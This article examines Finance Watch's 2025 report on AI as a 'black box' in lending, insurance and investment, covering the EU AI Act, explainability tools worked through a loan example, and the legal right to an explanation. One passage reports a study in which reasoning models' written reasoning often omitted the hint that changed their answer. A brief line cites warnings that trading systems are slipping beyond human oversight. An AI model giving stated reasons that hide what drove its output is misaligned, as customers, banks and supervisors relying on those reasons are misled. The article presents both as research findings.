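# Finance Watch's report "Artificial intelligence in finance: how to trust a black box?"

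## The report, its author and the rules it addressed

*Artificial intelligence in finance: how to trust a black box?* is a policy report published in March 2025 by Finance Watch, a non-profit association in Brussels that works on financial regulation. Thierry Philipponnat, the association's chief economist, wrote it. A "black box" is a system whose outputs people can see but whose reasons they cannot follow. Philipponnat argues that AI models are black boxes, and that their opacity conflicts with the accountability, responsibility and transparency on which financial regulation rests. He asks the European Union to extend its AI law to all financial services and to make providers of AI-powered services responsible for damage caused by an AI system's output.

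Finance Watch probably published the report on 4 March 2025. Its own web page for the report bears that date, as does Table.Media's *Finance Watch* (2025), a news story about the report's demands. *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2025), a post on a European consumer law blog, is dated 5 March and says the report came out "today".

According to the blog post, the report covers opaque credit decisions, discriminatory pricing, misleading financial advice, supervisors who struggle to keep pace with the firms they oversee, and financial institutions' reliance on a few AI suppliers. Finance Watch has since repeated the central argument in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, its reply to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the global financial system.

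### Finance Watch and Thierry Philipponnat

Finance Watch grew out of a petition by politicians who thought that banks had too much influence in Brussels. In June 2010, after the financial crisis, 22 members of the European Parliament from all the major political groups launched the petition, which called for a counterweight to the financial lobby. Another 140 elected officials from across Europe signed it. The association registered under Belgian law in April 2011 and held its founding general assembly that June.

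Finance Watch lists 109 members in more than twenty European countries. They include the European consumer organisation BEUC, the European Trade Union Confederation, Oxfam and Transparency International EU, along with several dozen individuals, many of them academics or retired finance professionals. Applicants must satisfy the board that they are independent of the financial industry.

Much of Finance Watch's money comes from the EU. The European Commission's *Evaluation report of the Union programme to support specific activities* (2020) put the association's EU grants at €2,686,957 between May 2017 and the end of 2019, and described it as "largely dependent on EU funding". Under the programme's rules, the EU could pay at most 60% of eligible costs. Third parties, chiefly the Swiss-based MAVA foundation, covered most of the rest. EU project funding and grants from charitable foundations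 are still the main sources of income, alongside donations and membership fees.

Finance Watch is a small organisation, with 15.3 full-time-equivalent staff in 2024, down from 16.5 in 2023, according to its entry in Signumi's commercial company database. Isabelle Buscke has been its Secretary General since January 2026, according to AK EUROPA, the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, which is a member of Finance Watch.

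The report is advocacy from an organisation that exists to argue for tighter rules on finance, so a reader should expect it to argue one side. The Commission's evaluators found that the people they surveyed and interviewed rated Finance Watch's work highly, and that lawmakers had adopted some of its amendments, for example on a pan-European pension product. They also cautioned that nobody can credit a piece of EU legislation to one group's lobbying.

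Philipponnat spent about twenty years in the industry he now criticises. According to the biography published by EFRAG, which advises the Commission on corporate reporting standards, he started in finance in 1985 and worked for UBS and BNP Paribas, among others. In 2004 he became global head of equity derivatives at Euronext.liffe, the derivatives arm of the Euronext exchange group. Traders price derivatives with mathematical models, so he knew how much finance relied on models well before machine learning became common there. He then moved to campaigning, first for Amnesty International, and co-founded Finance Watch, which he ran until 2014. He returned in 2019 as head of research and advocacy and became chief economist in January 2022.

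Philipponnat sat on the board of the AMF, the French markets regulator, from 2013 to 2022. He has also served on the sanctions committee and the scientific committee of the ACPR, which supervises French banks and insurers. A sanctions committee has to establish which firm broke which rule and what it should pay. To do that, it must be able to trace a decision to someone who answers for it, and Philipponnat worries that this won't be possible when AI is involved.

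### What AI does in lending, insurance and investment

A bank deciding on a consumer loan needs a creditworthiness assessment, a judgement of how likely the applicant is to repay. Lenders have long made this judgement with scorecards, which award points for things such as income, years in the current job and past arrears. The lender adds up the points and compares the total with a cut-off. Anyone who has the scorecard can redo the sum and see which item led to a rejection.

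A machine-learning model does the same job by learning from the records of many past borrowers, including whether each one repaid. Training adjusts the model until its predictions fit those outcomes as closely as possible. The model may draw on hundreds of variables, and the effect of one can depend on the values of many others. For each new applicant it produces a single number, usually an estimated probability of default. The lender then uses that number, under its own policy, to approve or refuse the loan or to set an interest rate. The number may well be more accurate than the scorecard's total, but a loan officer can no longer check it with a short sum.

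Insurers use similar models to estimate what a customer is likely to claim and to set premiums. Investment firms use them to forecast prices, manage risk and suggest products to clients. Much of the activity is more routine. Beau (2025), writing as first deputy governor of the Banque de France, lists using AI to read documents, analyse photographs, personalise customer service, and detect fraud and money laundering. Beau also shares at least part of Finance Watch's diagnosis, warning that errors in calibrating complex models can lead to systematic losses and that the "black box" problem makes this danger worse.

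Financial firms already used AI widely when the report appeared. Half a year earlier, Eurofi's *AI Act* (2024), a briefing from a think tank on European financial regulation, had described both fintech start-ups and established firms using AI to automate routine tasks and predict markets. Use has grown since. The AMF's *The use of AI by financial market participants in France* (2026), based on questionnaires to supervised firms, listed companies, and law and audit firms, reports steady growth over several years and a profound change in professional practice. The European Parliament's *Impact de l'intelligence artificielle sur le secteur financier* (2025), a summary of a resolution from November 2025, describes AI as widely adopted in financial services across the Union, with institutions gradually starting to experiment with generative AI, which produces text or images. Parliament also described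 the use of AI to score individual borrowers, the use that matters most for Philipponnat's argument, as widespread and growing.

Belling, who heads the Czech National Bank's department for financial regulation, writes in *Scaling AI in Czech finance* (2026) that pilot projects are now common but credible expansion beyond them is scarce. According to Belling, the firms that manage it can show where their data came from, why a model behaves as it does and who in the organisation is accountable. This is one official's impression of one national market, and Belling gives no count of firms. But if it holds more widely, the opacity that troubles Finance Watch is also a practical obstacle for the banks.

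### The AI Act in March 2025

Philipponnat wants to extend the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Act applies to every sector and imposes heavier duties on riskier uses. It has 113 articles, 180 recitals (the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles) and 13 annexes (Almada, 2024, *The EU AI Act*).

The top tier covers practices that the Act bans outright, such as social scoring, which means rating people by their behaviour or personal traits and then treating them badly in an unrelated setting or out of proportion to what they did. The next tier covers high-risk systems, which firms may sell and use if they meet strict conditions. The Act also sets lighter transparency duties. For example, a company must tell customers when they are talking to a chatbot, unless that is obvious. Most AI falls outside these categories and carries almost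 no new duties under the Act. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, such as the large language models on which many other products run.

For finance, what counts is the high-risk level, and Annex III of the Act lists the uses that belong there. Two of them are financial:

- Point 5(b) covers AI systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score.
- Point 5(c) covers AI systems for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, again where natural persons are concerned.

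The recitals give the reasons for this choice. A credit score can determine whether someone gets a loan, housing, electricity or a telephone contract, and a model trained on past lending can repeat past discrimination. A mispriced life or health policy can leave a person without cover.

A company that develops such a system is a "provider" under the Act. It must manage the system's risks, check the quality of the training data, write technical documentation, build in automatic logging and design the system so that people can oversee it. Before putting the system on the market, it must also test it against the Act's requirements, which for these two uses it does itself, without an outside auditor. The bank or insurer that uses the system, called the "deployer", must assign competent staff to oversee it, monitor how it performs, tell people that it is using the system in decisions about them,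 and assess the likely effect on their fundamental rights before first use. A bank that builds its own scoring model has both sets of duties.

The Act exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they only carry out a narrow procedural task. Lenders will find this exemption hard to use because it excludes any system that profiles individuals, and predicting from personal data whether someone will repay is a standard case of profiling.

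Point 5(b) of the annex expressly excludes AI systems that firms use to detect financial fraud from the high-risk category. The corresponding recital is narrower, covering only fraud-detection systems that EU law provides for, but recitals only guide the reading of the binding text, and the annex is worded broadly. Under the recital, models for calculating how much capital a bank or insurer must hold are not high-risk either. The fraud exemption has some odd results. If a bank rejects a loan applicant because a model predicts default, that model is high-risk and the full set of duties applies. If the bank rejects the same person because another model flagged the application as suspicious, that model is not high-risk, even though the applicant is still refused a loan and may be just as puzzled about why.

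Many other financial uses of AI also fall outside the two points. Both points concern natural persons, so they do not cover a model that scores a company for a business loan. They also do not cover motor and home insurance, investment advice to savers, or trading. Older financial laws still govern these activities, but the AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply to them, and Philipponnat wants the EU to close this gap.

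When the report came out in March 2025, the Act's high-risk duties did not yet apply even to the two listed uses. The bans had applied since 2 February 2025, but the duties for the uses in Annex III were due to start on 2 August 2026, so no European lender yet had to meet them for its credit-scoring models. The Commission later proposed to delay them further. Norwood (2026), in slides setting out Finance Watch's position, counts this as a weakening of consumer protection.

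## Finance Watch's case: why opaque models escape accountability

Philipponnat wants the AI Act to cover more of finance because of how AI models reach their conclusions. According to *Artificial intelligence in financial services*, the post on the consumer law blog, his report raises four concerns and makes three recommendations. In the summer of 2026, Finance Watch restated the reasoning behind them in *Response to Consultation*, its reply to the Financial Stability Board (FSB). The reply refers readers to Philipponnat's report for details. The FSB (2026) published its draft guidance on 10 June and took comments until 22 July.

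According to the blog post's summary of the 2025 report, AI is testing the core principles of financial regulation, and black boxes make human oversight and intervention impossible. In 2026 Finance Watch wrote that the "very nature of AI is at odds with" those principles, but called human intervention "impractical, if not impossible". The 2026 text describes a deeper conflict but leaves a little more room for oversight. It also sets out an argument about correlation and causation that is not in the blog post.

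### The argument from causation

A credit-scoring model learns which combinations of traits went together with missed payments, but not why a particular borrower stopped paying. The reason may have been an illness or a divorce that the records don't show. Finance Watch calls this way of learning inductive logic. It argues that people use induction too, but also other methods such as deduction (applying a general rule to a case), abduction (inferring the most likely explanation of what they see) and intuition. This contrast fits credit scoring well, but it fits recent language models less well because they can work through a deductive argument, even though they learned to do so from data.

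According to Finance Watch, financial regulation rests on causation. The rules assume that someone can connect a cause to its consequence "in every individual case" and not just in the aggregate. For example, a supervisor that wants to fine a bank for mistreating a customer has to show what the bank did to that customer, not just that banks of this type mistreat customers more often than others.

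Suppose the model gives a loan applicant a 17% chance of default and the bank's cut-off is 10%. The bank can tell the applicant that her risk score was too high, but if nobody can trace how the model arrived at 17%, the bank cannot justify the figure. The applicant cannot contest it, because she doesn't know which fact or assumption to dispute. If the model has learned a bad rule, the bank's engineers will struggle to correct it because they can't see it.

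An applicant who goes to court faces the same difficulty. Grozdanovski (2024), in *The Explanations One Needs for the Explanations One Gives*, concludes that people harmed by AI need explanations of the system to have a fair trial. A fair trial requires, among other things, "equality of arms", meaning that neither side is at a serious disadvantage in presenting its case. A claimant who cannot explain how the system produced the harm is at such a disadvantage against the company that built or bought it.

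Human oversight is supposed to catch bad decisions. But a loan officer who sees only a score of "17%" has no particular reason to overrule it. She can overrule some scores on a hunch, or she can accept them all, in which case the model is in effect making the decisions, regardless of the bank's procedures. If a decision turns out badly, the officer can say that she followed the model, the bank can blame the supplier, and the supplier can say that nobody programmed the rule in question. In Finance Watch's view, this is how opacity leads to a failure of accountability.

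Some research supports the claim that AI has loosened the link between finance and causal reasoning. In *The end of theory?*, Svetlova and Arnoldi (2026) draw on 22 interviews with finance professionals and 75 hours of observation at industry events to describe a "causal ignorance" in which firms know which factors go with an outcome but not why. One developer at a large investment bank, a computer scientist, told them he had never trained in finance or economics and did not know the traditional financial models. Those models were often unrealistic, but they offered a mechanism that people could reason about. Harry Markowitz's portfolio theory, for instance, shows how spreading money across different assets can reduce risk.

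Some of the professionals interviewed resist the models by overriding outputs they consider unreliable. One bank employee said his division had tried to build AI models for credit decisions, given up, and gone back to rule-based systems. Svetlova and Arnoldi still expect theory-free modelling to prevail, partly because relying on the output is quicker and easier than questioning it. Their study is exploratory, and 22 interviews cannot establish how common these practices are.

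### How opacity could cause harm

The blog post gives no figures for the report's four concerns, so how much weight they deserve depends on evidence from elsewhere. That evidence is better for some concerns than for others, and some of the harms depend more on opacity than others do.

Finance Watch's most general concern is that when nobody can follow a model's reasoning, customers, investors and regulators may fail to notice errors and biases, which can then persist for a long time. In a 2024 Bank of England survey that Svetlova and Arnoldi cite, only 34% of firms said they completely understood the AI they used, and 46% said they partially understood it. These are the firms' own estimates. Partial understanding may be enough for a tool that sorts documents, but it is more troubling for a model that sets premiums. Svetlova and Arnoldi's interviewees also worried about "drift", in which a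 model gets worse as new data come to differ from the data it learned from. One said that drift is often hard to catch early enough. If Belling is right about the firms that succeed in expanding their use of AI, however, the problem is not universal.

The report's clearest concern about consumers involves credit. Many people have what lenders call a "thin file", a credit history too short to judge. AI models can help these applicants by using other data about them, but applicants would not think to check such unfamiliar data for mistakes. International Banker's *To Improve Financial Inclusion, AI-Powered Credit Models Must Be Transparent and Contestable* (2026) points out that the models may err, so it is important that applicants can challenge a refusal.

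Price discrimination can be hard to detect. An insurer might charge some customers more because a model predicts that they won't shop around, rather than because they are more likely to claim. Each customer sees only her own quote, and if the model uses hundreds of variables, even the insurer may not know how much of the price reflects risk. Bad advice is even harder to detect. A saver who is steered into an unsuitable fund by an automated adviser may lose money years later and have no way to tell whether the cause was poor advice or bad luck.

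Finance Watch has since developed this part of its case in a second report, from July 2025, which ABBL, the Luxembourg bankers' association, describes as entirely about consumer risks from AI in retail finance. Norwood (2026), in *Financial inclusion and consumer rights in an AI world*, adds the unfair denial of insurance claims to the list. He also cites figures from EIOPA, the EU's insurance and pensions authority, that 50% of non-life insurers and 24% of life insurers in the EU use AI. Those figures show how many customers could be affected, but not that anyone has been harmed. An insurer could exploit loyal customers with a simple formula, but a black box also hides the practice, possibly even from the insurer's own compliance staff.

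The third concern is that supervisors may not be able to keep pace. A supervisor checking a traditional lender can read its credit policy, pull some files and see whether the two match. For an opaque model, the supervisor must test the system itself, which takes data, computing power and specialist staff. Supervisors largely agree that they have work to do, and Beau (2025) said that they must raise their skills and adapt their tools. By November 2026 the heads of ESMA, the EU's markets authority, and AMLA, its anti-money-laundering authority, were discussing the obstacles to changing their own working methods, according to Paperjam's *L'IA bouscule à son tour les régulateurs financiers européens*. Much of the problem is a shortage of skills and equipment, which money can fix, but even a well-staffed supervisor will struggle to understand a model that its own developers can't follow.

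The last concern, market stability, has the most official support but is the least connected to opacity. Financial firms increasingly rent their AI from outside suppliers, and the report warns of concentration risk, the danger that many firms rely on the same few suppliers and one failure hits them all. Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l'IA* reports that the European Central Bank has since issued a similar warning that AI concentrates the activities of banks and funds among a few American suppliers, and that an outage or a run of similar investment decisions could spread. Two economists at the European Stability Mechanism, the euro area's rescue fund, warned in July 2025 that AI-powered retail investing could encourage herd behaviour and that autonomous trading systems were evolving beyond human oversight (Paperjam's *How GenAI could trigger the next financial crisis*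 (2025)).

An outage, however, would do the same damage even if every model were readable, because customers of a supplier whose data centre fails lose their scorecards along with their neural networks. Opacity matters more for hidden flaws. If twenty banks rent the same model and it underestimates the risk of a certain type of mortgage, all twenty will lend too much on those mortgages, and they may all be unable to detect the error themselves. EU law already lets authorities oversee the resilience of some critical technology suppliers, but that oversight doesn't necessarily show them how a supplier's model works.

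### Scorecards rest on correlations too

A weakness of the causal argument is that finance relied on correlations long before machine learning. A scorecard may deduct 30 points from anyone who has been in their job for less than a year, because past borrowers with new jobs defaulted more often. The lender has not shown that a particular applicant's new job will cause her to default. An insurer charges even a careful 19-year-old driver more because 19-year-olds as a group have more accidents. Banks commonly estimate their possible trading losses from past price movements. If financial regulation required proof of a cause in every individual case, it would prohibit all of these practices.

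Anyone who has the scorecard can see that the new job lowered the applicant's score by 30 points. Correlation and opacity are therefore separate problems.

Selbst, a legal scholar, and Barocas, an information scientist, drew a similar distinction in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018), seven years before Philipponnat's report. They call a model "inscrutable" when its rules are so complex and interdependent that people cannot work out how it turns inputs into outputs. Whether a model is inscrutable partly depends on several mathematical properties. In a simple scorecard, extra income might always help by a predictable amount, whereas in a machine-learning model it might help one applicant and hurt another, or make no difference up to some threshold and then a large one. The number of variables also matters, because a person could graph these effects for two variables but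 not for two hundred.

A model is "nonintuitive", by contrast, when people can follow its rule but cannot see why the rule should hold. For example, a scorecard might deduct points for owning a particular brand of shoes, which is easy to follow but hard to explain. Selbst and Barocas argue that critics who complain of "mere correlation" are usually objecting to nonintuitive rules, which don't fit a familiar causal story. Requiring causal models would not solve the problem, because the real causes of human behaviour can be as complicated and surprising as any correlation, and a lender could in principle have a correct causal model of default that nobody could understand.

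Most of the purposes Finance Watch cares about require knowing why a lender refused a loan, rather than why the borrower would default. A scorecard fully explains the refusal, even though it reveals very little about the causes of default. An applicant who learns that she lost 30 points for a new job can reply that the bank has the wrong start date, and a court can check whether the bank applied its own rules.

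The argument therefore depends on opacity and would lose little without the claim about correlation. Finance Watch might even agree that "causation in every individual case" just means a traceable path from the facts about a customer to the decision about her. Scorecards would then pass the test, while black boxes would fail it. But the 2026 reply contrasts causation with "correlation logic" as such, a standard that scorecards would also fail.

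Finance Watch could also defend the stronger claim. People chose scorecard items that made sense, since income pays debts and past arrears suggest future ones. The correlations were acceptable because someone had checked them against an idea of how borrowing works. Machine learning removes that check when it finds its own patterns. In a supporting example from Svetlova and Arnoldi, an interviewee described credit models for which the only explanation available to a rejected applicant was "length of employment". She could not act on this, because she would not know whether she had been in the job too briefly, and so might be laid off, or too long, and so was unlikely to get a raise.

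This defence has some force, though less for conventional credit models than for newer ones. Selbst and Barocas note that experts usually pick the variables in fields such as credit, so a person has at least considered each of them. That is less certain for models that draw on alternative data for thin-file applicants. For either kind of model, a plausible story is weak protection because people are good at inventing one afterwards. One of Svetlova and Arnoldi's interviewees said that people can take "whatever economic intuition story they want" from a model's results.

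There is also evidence that correlations people understand can anger them as much as mysterious ones. *The Moral Limits of Predictive Practices* (2019), by the Stanford sociologist Barbara Kiviat, examines American policymakers' resistance to car insurers' use of credit scores to set prices. According to a summary on the sociology site The Society Pages, the policymakers objected because the results clashed with their ideas of good and bad behaviour, not because the scores were confusing. Some wanted exceptions for people whose credit had suffered after, say, the death of a spouse. Kiviat's later national survey, reported in *Which Data Fairly Differentiate?*, found that Americans make strong moral distinctions between types of data even when told that all of them predict claims or defaults.

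Transparency makes such disputes possible, even though it would not settle them. The policymakers could argue about credit scores because they knew that insurers were using them. R Street's *Why 'big data' will force insurance companies to think hard about race*, a commentary from an American free-market think tank, observes that regulators feel able to distinguish proper from improper uses of credit data, but that the distinction is much less clear for black-box models, which might pick up on personal details that stand in for race. This is a better argument for Finance Watch than the one about causation, and it comes from a group that does not generally favor regulation.

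### Can someone answer for a model that nobody understands?

Human decisions are not very transparent either. Finance Watch counts intuition among the methods that people use and AI lacks, but a loan officer's intuition is hard to trace, and the reasons she writes down may not be her real ones. Still, a manager can question her, and a court can call her as a witness. The bank can discipline her, which gives her a reason to be careful.

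Zetzsche, Arner and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, propose that the law should deal with black boxes by "putting the human in the loop" and making people in the firm responsible for what its AI does. A manager who is personally responsible for a model can't use her failure to understand it as an excuse, and she has a strong incentive to avoid models she can't follow. The FSB's draft guidance, which sets out 12 practices, similarly gives the board and senior management a pivotal role, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB consults on sound practices for responsible adoption of AI* (2026).

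Finance Watch welcomed those practices but said that voluntary adoption would not be enough. Its argument also suggests that a responsible manager who cannot follow the model has little control over it, despite their title. One developer of trading software told Svetlova and Arnoldi, somewhat sarcastically, that if AI products complied with regulation, many traders would use this as an excuse to rely on them heavily.

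The law can still make someone pay for the damage an opaque model causes, as Philipponnat assumes when he asks the EU to hold providers liable for it. But opacity threatens the other half of accountability, the duty to give reasons. A bank could compensate every customer who proved a loss and still be unable to tell a rejected applicant whether it had made a mistake.

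## Can AI decisions in finance be explained well enough?

A bank can only tell a rejected applicant whether it made a mistake if someone can explain its model. In its 2026 reply to the FSB, Finance Watch wrote that the outputs of AI systems are "by definition" beyond human analysis. Yet in the same answer it warned that people could lose confidence in financial markets without "robust explainability requirements". Finance Watch may want these requirements to work as a ban, so that a lender that can't explain its model has to stop using it. But if it expects lenders to comply, opacity must be at least partly fixable.

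Explainability is the degree to which a lender can give a person a true and usable account of why a model produced an output. A printout of every number inside a neural network would be accurate, but a loan applicant could not use it. A letter attributing her rejection to her income would be easy to understand, but it would be false if the model had relied on something else. To explain a decision, lenders can use a model simple enough to read, calculate how much each factor contributed to a black box's output, or work out what change would have led to a different decision.

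An invented example shows how these approaches differ. A lender's model predicts the risk of default from two warning signs, short employment and high card use (owing most of one's credit card limit). The lender refuses anyone whose predicted risk is above 9%.

| Warning signs | Predicted risk of default | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4% | Approve |
| Short employment only | 8% | Approve |
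| High card use only | 10% | Refuse |
| Both | 30% | Refuse |

An applicant with both signs asks why the lender turned her down.

### Models simple enough to read

Here the lender could show her the table, because it contains the whole model. But the table doubles in length with each new yes-or-no sign, and with 30 signs it would have more than a billion rows. A scorecard stays short by giving each sign a fixed effect. If short employment always added 4 points and high card use always added 6, though, the scorecard would put this applicant's risk at 14%, less than half the 30% in the table. The lender could fix this by adding an item worth 16 points for having both signs, and its staff could still read the scorecard. A machine-learning model may have picked up thousands of such combinations, too many for anyone to read as extra items on a scorecard.

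The accuracy a lender loses by choosing a readable model therefore depends on how many combinations matter. The lender can measure this loss by testing both kinds of model on the same past borrowers. It has little reason to use the black box if the improvement is small. But if the black box is much more accurate, choosing the readable model also hurts applicants, because it will turn down more people who would have repaid.

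Svetlova and Arnoldi found that finance professionals often prefer to use machine learning for standardised tasks such as compliance checks. Their interviewees included the bank employee whose division went back to rule-based credit models.

### Dividing up the score

Another option is to keep the black box and calculate how much each factor contributed to its output. The best-known method comes from game theory. In 1953 the American mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out a fair way to divide a team's winnings among players who had contributed different amounts. In a credit model, the factors are the players, and they share the increase in predicted risk. The Shapley value of factor *i* is:

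$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

*N* is the full set of *n* factors, *S* is any group of factors that leaves out *i*, and *v(S)* is the model's prediction when only the factors in *S* are present. The square brackets contain the increase in risk from adding *i* to that group. The fraction weights this increase by the probability that, if the factors were added one at a time in random order, exactly those in *S* would be added before *i*.

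With two factors, there are two possible orders. If short employment comes first, it raises the risk by 4 points, from 4% to 8%. If it comes second, it raises the risk by 20 points, from 10% to 30%. The average is 12 points. High card use adds 6 points if it comes first and 22 if it comes second, for an average of 14. The two values add up to 26 points, the gap between 4% and 30%.

The applicant might conclude from these numbers that fixing either sign would help about equally. But if she had been in her job for longer, her risk would have been 10% and the lender would still have refused her. With lower card use, it would have been 8% and she would have got the loan. The Shapley values are misleading here because most of the increase comes from the combination. Her short time in the job alone adds 4 points and her high card use alone adds 6, but having both adds another 16, which Shapley's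 method splits equally between them.

In the example, a warning sign can simply be absent, but every real applicant has an income and an age. To leave one of these out, analysts have to substitute something, such as other applicants' values, and different substitutes can produce different Shapley values for the same decision. Each added factor also doubles the number of groups, so software such as SHAP, which applies Shapley's idea to machine learning, often has to approximate. LIME, another popular tool, fits a simple, readable model to the black box's outputs for cases similar to the applicant's, but this model may not match the black box well.

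### What would have changed the decision

A counterfactual explanation tells the applicant what change would have led to approval. In this case, the lender would tell her that it would have approved the loan if her card use had been lower. She can act on that, and the lender can check it by rerunning the model with only that fact changed. This works even if nobody understands the model's inner workings.

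However, there is often more than one such change. If the lender's cut-off were 11%, either lower card use or longer employment would have been enough, and the lender would have to choose which to mention. A model with hundreds of variables may offer thousands of possible changes, including useless ones such as being ten years older. A lender that wanted to avoid awkward questions could choose a change that didn't involve its most controversial variable. The advice can also go out of date if the lender retrains its model before the applicant reapplies.

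Neither Shapley values nor counterfactuals show what causes people to default. If the applicant pays off her card with money borrowed from her brother, her score falls to 8%, but she still owes as much as before.

This limit is central to Svetlova and Arnoldi's argument. Several of their interviewees said they had dealt effectively with the explainability problem by using such tools. Svetlova and Arnoldi disagree, because firms that use the tools know no more about causes than they did before. They add that academic research on machine learning that models causes is progressing, but that financial institutions still use it very little.

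The interviewees and the researchers seem to be answering different questions. The tools explain the bank's model but not why borrowers behave as they do. Explaining the model is usually enough for an applicant who wants to contest a refusal. A counterfactual, unlike a Shapley value, would have cleared up the confusion for the applicant who heard only "length of employment". Not knowing the causes of borrowers' behaviour is a bigger problem for the bank's risk managers, who have to guard against drift.

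### When a language model gives its own reasons

These methods work best on models that turn a table of facts into a number. In *Managing explanations*, a paper from the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) say that large language models are often difficult to explain. Yet a language model can produce a fluent explanation of its own answer, and a bank might be tempted to pass that on to the customer.

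In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested how far people can trust such explanations. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. When the hint led a model to change its answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39%. Both models are now well out of date, so these percentages may not hold for current ones, but the results show that plausible reasoning can leave out what led the model to its answer.

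The experiment used a kind of counterfactual, in which the researchers changed one thing and checked whether the answer changed. A bank could do the same by resubmitting an application with one fact altered. It would need to repeat the test several times, because language models can give different answers to the same question. This would be slower than asking the model for its reasons but would give better evidence.

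### Explanations for different people

In *Implementing effective surveillance of AI in the financial sector*, Beau (2025) writes that certain results are often "difficult, if not impossible" to explain, although some tools help. He concludes that different people need different explanations. Staff who use a system every day should understand its limits well enough to avoid both distrusting it completely and trusting it blindly. Internal controllers and auditors need more technical detail, and customers must have a right to an explanation of the decision.

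In the loan example, a loan officer should know that the two warning signs are much worse together than apart. The applicant mainly needs to know about her card use, and an auditor should see the whole table. A real model has no such table, so the auditor has to test the model to find out how it behaves. The ACPR (2020), the French supervisor that Beau represents, suggested that auditors examine the code and data, use explanation methods, and also test the algorithm as a black box by comparing it with a "challenger" model and running it on their own benchmark data. Such tests can uncover bad behaviour even if nobody can explain it, but they can only cover the cases that the auditors think to include.

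The amount of explanation needed could also depend on what is at stake. *Managing explanations* defines explainability as the extent to which people can explain a model's output to a human, so it is a matter of degree. According to a summary by CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking law, the paper rejects a strict division between explainable and unexplainable models. It proposes that requirements depend on how critical the use is and how complex the model is. An internal chatbot, for example, would need less transparency than a system that directly affects customers. The summary also warns that existing rules, if applied strictly, effectively prohibit the most advanced models, depriving banks of potentially better risk management tools.

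Banks stand to benefit from flexible requirements. AFME, which represents banks and other firms in Europe's capital markets, supports the development of machine learning and has offered to work with regulators on transparency.

Matching the explanation to the risk is sensible, but it helps least in the cases that most worry Finance Watch. Refusing someone a loan is a serious decision by any reasonable measure, so the lender's explanation would still have to meet a high standard. Explaining the model well to auditors wouldn't make up for explaining it poorly to the applicant.

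### The right to an explanation in EU law

EU law already gives some applicants a right to an explanation. On 27 February 2025, a few days before Finance Watch published its report, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on what that right involves. The case (C-203/22) began when a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, according to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025). An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet Austria had broken the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, by failing to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". Another court then asked the CJEU what the company had to do in practice.

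The CJEU held that the company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied", so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used and how. According to the CJEU's digest of the judgment, neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because people need a concise and intelligible explanation. The complexity of the calculation doesn't excuse the company from explaining it. The national court may, however, find it sufficient to tell the customer how much the result would have changed if her data had been different.

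That last option is a counterfactual explanation, which lenders can already provide. In the loan example, the lender could list the data it used and tell the applicant that lower card use would have reduced her predicted risk to 8%. This would probably satisfy the ruling, which doesn't require the lender to know what causes default.

The ruling's requirements are less clear for a true black box. Data Protection Report, a legal blog, notes that producing counterfactual explanations for such a model may take a lot of time and resources and still give only approximate results. The word "actually" in the ruling suggests that a plausible explanation isn't enough. A lender that passes on a language model's stated reasons without testing them therefore takes a considerable legal risk. If it can't find an explanation that passes testing, it may have to switch to a simpler model.

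The ruling also limits the use of secrecy as an excuse. Some models are opaque to customers only because the company won't reveal how they work. A company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must now show it to the competent authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see. The blog Data Protection Report questions whether these bodies have the expertise to assess it. It also cites a study of AI in credit decisions from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority that supports the CJEU's preference for short explanations. Participants who were told more about an algorithm's inner workings showed worse judgement on average.

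The GDPR right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing of personal data. But AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024) points out that the CJEU interpreted this broadly in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, so an automated step that plays a determining role in the final decision can itself count as a decision. A bank therefore can't get around the right just by having an employee approve whatever the score implies.

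Article 86 of the AI Act covers more of the decisions that people and machines make together than the GDPR does. The text published in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* applies to decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems in Annex III, including those for credit scoring and for life and health insurance. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide this right, so where the GDPR provides it, the GDPR applies instead.

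On a narrow reading, Article 86 requires less than a full account of the model. A bank could explain that the score led to the refusal, that a loan officer reviewed it, and that card use was a main element. BEUC, a member of Finance Watch, reads the article more broadly. Its *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that the CJEU's reasoning also applies to Article 86, and that an explanation must let consumers recognise possible breaches of the AI Act, such as biased data or a lack of effective human oversight. Neither a Shapley value nor a counterfactual for a single applicant could do that, because finding biased data requires comparing many applicants and finding poor oversight requires the bank's records. If courts adopt BEUC's reading, lenders will have to provide much more than current explanation tools produce.

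It is also unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, and the amended timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* does not list Article 86 among the postponed provisions. But the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk, and the main duties for those systems, now start on 2 December 2027. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) traces this delay to the AI Omnibus, a law that amended the Act in July 2026. A bank could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain until December 2027.

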